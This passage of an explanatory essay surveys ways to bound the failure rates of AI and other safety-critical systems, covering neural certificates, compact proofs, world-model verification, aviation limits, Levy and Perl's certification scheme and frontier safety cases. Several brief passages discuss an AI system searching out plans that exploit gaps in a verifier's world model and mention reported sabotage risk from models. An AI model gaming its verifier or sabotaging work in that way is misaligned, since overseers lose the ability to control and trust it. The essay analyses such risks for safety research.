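ARIA is trying to use neural certificates to make physical systems less work to verify. A certificate can prove a limit on the probability of harm if it is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever harm has occurred, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching harm is then at most B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The gambling argument uses the same mathematics. A neural network can search for a suitable B, and a separate program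 only has to check the three conditions.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

One could also try to understand the network and prove something about it directly, instead of checking the system's actions against a world model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers, aiming to prove a lower bound on their accuracy. Such a bound is a probabilistic guarantee that comes from a proof instead of a sample.

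The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This takes about 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. A researcher who understands how the network works can write a shorter proof. For example, if the network's attention mechanism always picks out the largest number, a proof can establish this by comparing pairs of numbers, of which there are only about 4,000, and then treat many inputs together. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

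The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. No explanation of a network is exact, and a proof has to allow for all the leftover errors pushing in the worst direction. Suppose there are 1,000 errors of size 0.01. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10, which could easily make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

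Later work has used the method mainly to judge explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025, and recommends compact proofs for measuring how accurate and simple an explanation is. That seems a good use for them. A proof about a one-layer network that compares numbers is very far from a guarantee about a commercial language model.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often be easier to understand than networks. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than the strategy of a strong chess player.

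### Can the world model match the world?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real program. Both points are fair, but neither affects a filter like Baheri and Wei's, which needs no proof about the network.

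His stronger objection is that a proof about a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Other critics point to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software. The proofs did not cover the parachute, the atmosphere or a broken transistor, and by one analysis software and computer failures account for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission.

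Supporters reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and a monitor can raise the alarm if it reaches 50. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them.

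This reply works for systems that people understand well and can isolate, such as a pump or a computer network. In more open settings, a model broad enough to include everything that could happen usually includes disasters after almost every action, so the verifier can't certify anything useful. Learning the model from data doesn't solve this problem. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a learned model can predict plausible observations without being precise enough for safe decisions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe to rely on, because errors can spread from observations into plans and persist when the system learns from the results.

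Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model well. This is less convincing, because the AI might have a good model while its overseers don't. The AI also needs only one plan to work, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose.

For the same reason, the formula (1 − ε)^n may be too optimistic. It treats errors in the model as random events with a fixed maximum rate, but an AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may tend to find the situations in which the model is wrong. A model that is wrong in one situation out of a thousand could then be wrong about nearly every plan the system proposes.

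### Writing down what counts as harm

The argument about specifications has centred on machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines come with proofs that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics noted that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

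Supporters answered that they had meant a narrower proposal, in which a board of experts could approve a list of safe sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This specification is precise and seems feasible for the machine's software. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI agent that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit, and the critics' objection to that version is sound.

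As a compromise, one supporter has suggested checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell, and refusing the sequence if so. This would block some useful gene therapies, which is an acceptable loss for the sake of safety. It would also miss any harm that doesn't require entering cells in this way, such as a sequence that lets bacteria produce a poison.

The proposal is even harder to apply to language. The pharmacy's limit on doses is easy to specify, but "never give harmful advice" isn't, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and how. Supporters of the proposal now largely accept the critics' argument that it doesn't suit general chatbots. They recommend it instead for areas such as power grids and supply chains, which are still important uses.

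### Whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere

Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. For most systems this is the better place to start, because it takes far less work than a formal model. A proof also depends on good threat modelling, since Baheri and Wei's guarantee fails if the list of outcomes is incomplete.

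A proof becomes worthwhile when the threats are known but interact in too many ways for a person to check. Someone can work through a few rules for the chlorine pump by hand for three steps, but not for ten pumps over a week. Supporters also argue that governments or companies that don't trust each other could all check the same certificate. These parties would still need evidence that the certificate belongs to the machine in front of them and that nobody has altered its hardware. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges.

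Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that the world would accept having only AI systems that produce verified answers or software. He expected them to lose to systems trained in the usual way, and pointed out that a simple loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them. Advocates had hoped that regulation and shared infrastructure would prevent this. So far events have supported his view, since companies now sell agents widely and ARIA has stopped counting on an agreement about gatekeepers. Verified filters can still protect particular systems, such as a water supply or a hospital's records, from any agents people connect to them.

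## Failure rates that regulators require or could require

A verifier can prove that a system's risk stays below a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has given numerical limits for aircraft system failures since 1982. Its current guidance for large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets stricter limits for failures that do more harm.

| Worst result of the failure | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
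|---|---|
| Distress and possibly injuries among passengers ("major") | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious injury or death of a few people ("hazardous") | about 1 in 10 million |
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft ("catastrophic") | about 1 in a billion |

The last limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as a total of one accident in 10 million flight hours, divided among about 100 types of failure that could cause one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, which would have about a 10% chance of experiencing a particular failure of this kind even once.

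### Why testing can't establish one in a billion

By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that failures occur at most once per billion flight hours, with 95% confidence, would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would need 340. The target is roughly 270 times as strict as the one in RAND's analysis of driverless cars, if the cars average 25 miles per hour.

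In 1993, two papers examined whether better statistics could get around this. One, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, looked at reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that, for the six programs in the experiment, finding just the last of the necessary bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years on average.

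Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run within an hour is about one in 100 million. If every failure of one version coincided with a failure of another, the chance would be about 0.5%.

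Butler and Finelli showed that feasible tests can't settle which of these is closer to the truth. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson were able to measure joint failures in an experiment. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably in part because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle.

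Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and the observer starts by treating all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀ · e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

> ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ · e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

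When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 95% chance, the failure-free test has to last 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. A fleet that will fly 100 million hours would need a test of 1.9 billion hours.

An observer who is more confident before testing can be more confident afterwards, but nearly all of that final confidence then comes from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably last a million, which requires believing more or less the same thing before the test. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify so strong a belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand,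 the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%.

### What certifiers do instead

Aviation regulators rely first on design. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and to make sure the failure isn't catastrophic. Airliners therefore have backup systems, which designers keep apart so that one can't damage another.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent parts to calculate a very low overall rate without observing it, as Mobileye proposed to do for cameras and radar. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also regards calculated rates as a supplement to engineering judgement, and accepts them up to three times the limit.

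The multiplication doesn't work for bugs, because identical copies of a program share them. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178, therefore set no failure probability for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote its drafters, who had concluded that the available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead have to follow a controlled process of tracing the program back to its requirements, reviewing the code and testing it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting a method that couldn't demonstrate it.

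The process has nevertheless worked well. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification, and that the software-related accidents they know of came from mistakes in the requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down, so even software that met the requirements would have been dangerous.

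*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how good engineering reduces the need for testing. If the engineering justifies 95% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. For a new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough for that year, and each year of safe flying would support confidence in the next.

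Even in the worst case, the chance of getting through those 10n hours is about 96%. But software with a 95% chance of having no dangerous faults already had at least a 95% chance of getting through them before the tests, so almost all of the confidence comes from the engineering.

In several industries, developers collect all this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. Some claims don't need a probability. For example, a civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely.

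### Neural networks on aircraft

The FAA's rule covers any equipment on the aircraft, including neural networks. If one wrong output could by itself destroy the aircraft, a low failure rate would not normally make the design acceptable. Adding a second copy of the network wouldn't help, because both copies would make the same mistake.

The controlled process is also hard to apply, because an engineer can trace a line of code to a requirement but can't do the same for one of a network's millions of weights. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA distinguishes networks that finish learning before they fly from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure does little harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year on networks that assist or work alongside a human crew. EASA asks developers to document and control how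 they choose data and how they train and test the network. A European standards group is also working with EASA on how to certify such networks.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible and put a simpler, conventionally verified guard around it. This works well if the guard can check the network's output against an independent measurement, such as the aircraft's altitude. A guard that has to detect a pedestrian in a camera image probably needs a neural network of its own.

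### A regulator's limit and a developer's sample

Levy and Perl want AI regulation to set a numerical limit on failure rates, as aviation regulation does. In the certification scheme they proposed in April 2026, a regulator fixes δ, the highest failure rate it will tolerate, and ε, the range of disturbances the system must handle. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, at a confidence level such as 99%. The system passes if that bound is no higher than δ. Neither the developer nor an outside checker needs to look inside the network.

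Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The regulator divides this limit among the conditions that the camera will meet:

> Σ (share of hours with condition i) · P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ.

If glare occurs in 10% of hours, lens scratches matter in 1% and sensor noise is always present, then limits of 3, 30 and 0.4 failures per billion hours in those respective conditions give an overall limit of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 failure per billion hours.

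The developer tests the network on randomly disturbed copies of images in which it correctly detects a pedestrian. For each copy, a program called RoMA records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a failure. The developer averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

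The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a failure requires a score six standard deviations above the average, the curve gives a probability of one in a billion, even if no score came close. This is risky, because a curve with slightly thicker tails could look the same over a thousand samples and give a probability hundreds of times higher.

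Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. They cite earlier comparisons of RoMA with exact counts. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact counts and took less than 16 minutes. On a language model that received text with random typing errors, it estimated that 94.44% of outputs would stay correct, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the failure rate the braking system would have to stay below.

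Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so systems that are safe enough could fail to get certificates. It makes certification practically impossible for their own target, because reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion images, or 73,000 years at a million images a second. The zero-failure bound would need 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

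The scheme's limit is also per hour, but its test measures failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one bad image were enough to cause a failure, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. The test also uses only images that the network classified correctly before they were disturbed, so the certificate doesn't cover pedestrians whom the network misses on a clear day with a clean lens.

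Levy and Perl also admit that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the certificate is void if conditions on the road move outside ε. They add that, at 99% confidence, a system that fails more often than the limit allows still has up to a 1% chance of being certified.

If the scores don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl would let the developer redefine ε until they do. For a language model, this could mean testing it on synonyms instead of typing errors. Customers would still make typing errors, but the certificate wouldn't cover them, because the developer would have chosen ε to suit the method. The most valuable part of the proposal is that it separates choosing a limit from measuring against it, and regulators could adopt that separation without RoMA.

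### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to carry out a conformity assessment before they sell them. Under Article 9, providers have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies a failure rate or a confidence level.

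Levy and Perl are right that the Act contains no measurable definition of acceptable risk, but it mentions thresholds, so a certificate like theirs would have an obvious use. They also cite legal scholars who object that providers largely certify themselves. A provider that chooses its own threshold has little reason to choose a strict one. Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but Levy and Perl find that nearly all current AI standards regulate how developers work rather than what their systems achieve.

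The EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold for general-purpose models based on the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations face extra obligations, regardless of how often they fail.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models usually define their thresholds by what a model can do, for example whether it could give substantial help with a cyberattack. Crossing such a threshold triggers extra precautions, but the threshold doesn't limit how often those precautions may fail. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not completely negligible. The FAA also uses words, such as "extremely improbable", but it has attached numbers to them.

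The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of research priorities for AI safety from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research, and notes that better methods would reduce the need for large safety margins. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, give very low confidence in how a model will behave, and that the field has no theory for turning the results into a quantified level of confidence.

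Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier models don't follow enough of the method used in other industries, where work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in testing. Developers of frontier models mostly argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing dangerous.

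Feakins and colleagues criticise a template that supports the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Readers need that argument because no finite number of tests can show that a risk is zero. Feakins and colleagues want each developer to show, for example, how it changed a model's training to limit what the model knows about weapons.

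Some of the difference comes from the technology. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas an aircraft's designers specify its functions in advance. If a company builds on someone else's model, that model may also change after the safety case is complete. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the new system is no worse than the old one, which may never have been certified.

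Because of these difficulties, a frontier safety case can't simply copy one for an aircraft, but it should still cover training. A developer can record what it did during training to prevent the dangers it foresaw, even though it can't predict everything the model will be able to do.

### For and against a number

Levy and Perl's best argument for a numerical limit is that society accepts some failure rate anyway. When a government sets a speed limit, for instance, it accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. If no regulator sets a limit for an AI product, the developer effectively chooses one by releasing the product. Once a limit is public, people whom the product might harm can object to the limit, and outsiders can show when the product exceeds it.

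But the right failure rate depends on more than the average harm. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, who as head of Volkswagen said it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, where about 3,200 people die on the roads each year. The same rate also allows more failures in a service that is used more. One failure in a billion answers would mean one overdose about every three years for the pharmacy's chatbot, but two or three failures a day for a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day. And, as with prompt injection, a limit on the average rate offers little protection against attackers.

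The most serious objection is that nobody can check the strictest limits. Littlewood and Strigini mention the argument that such limits do more to provide grounds for future lawsuits than to protect users. They don't fully accept this argument, because anyone who assesses the risk of a whole power station has to assume some failure rate for its software.

Their paper also describes a sensible compromise from Britain's nuclear industry. Under draft guidance from 1991, a safety assessment could not assume that critical software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that figure at 95% confidence. Designers had to provide any further safety by other means, such as a separate shutdown system.

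A regulator could treat the pharmacy's chatbot in the same way. A limit of one answer in 10,000 recommending an overdose would be testable, but it would still allow 100 a day, so the regulator could also require a separate program that blocks any answer with a dose above the label's maximum. It would be easy to verify that the program compares the two numbers correctly, but harder to verify that it recognises "a couple more tablets after lunch" as a dose, so testers would have to measure how often it misses one.
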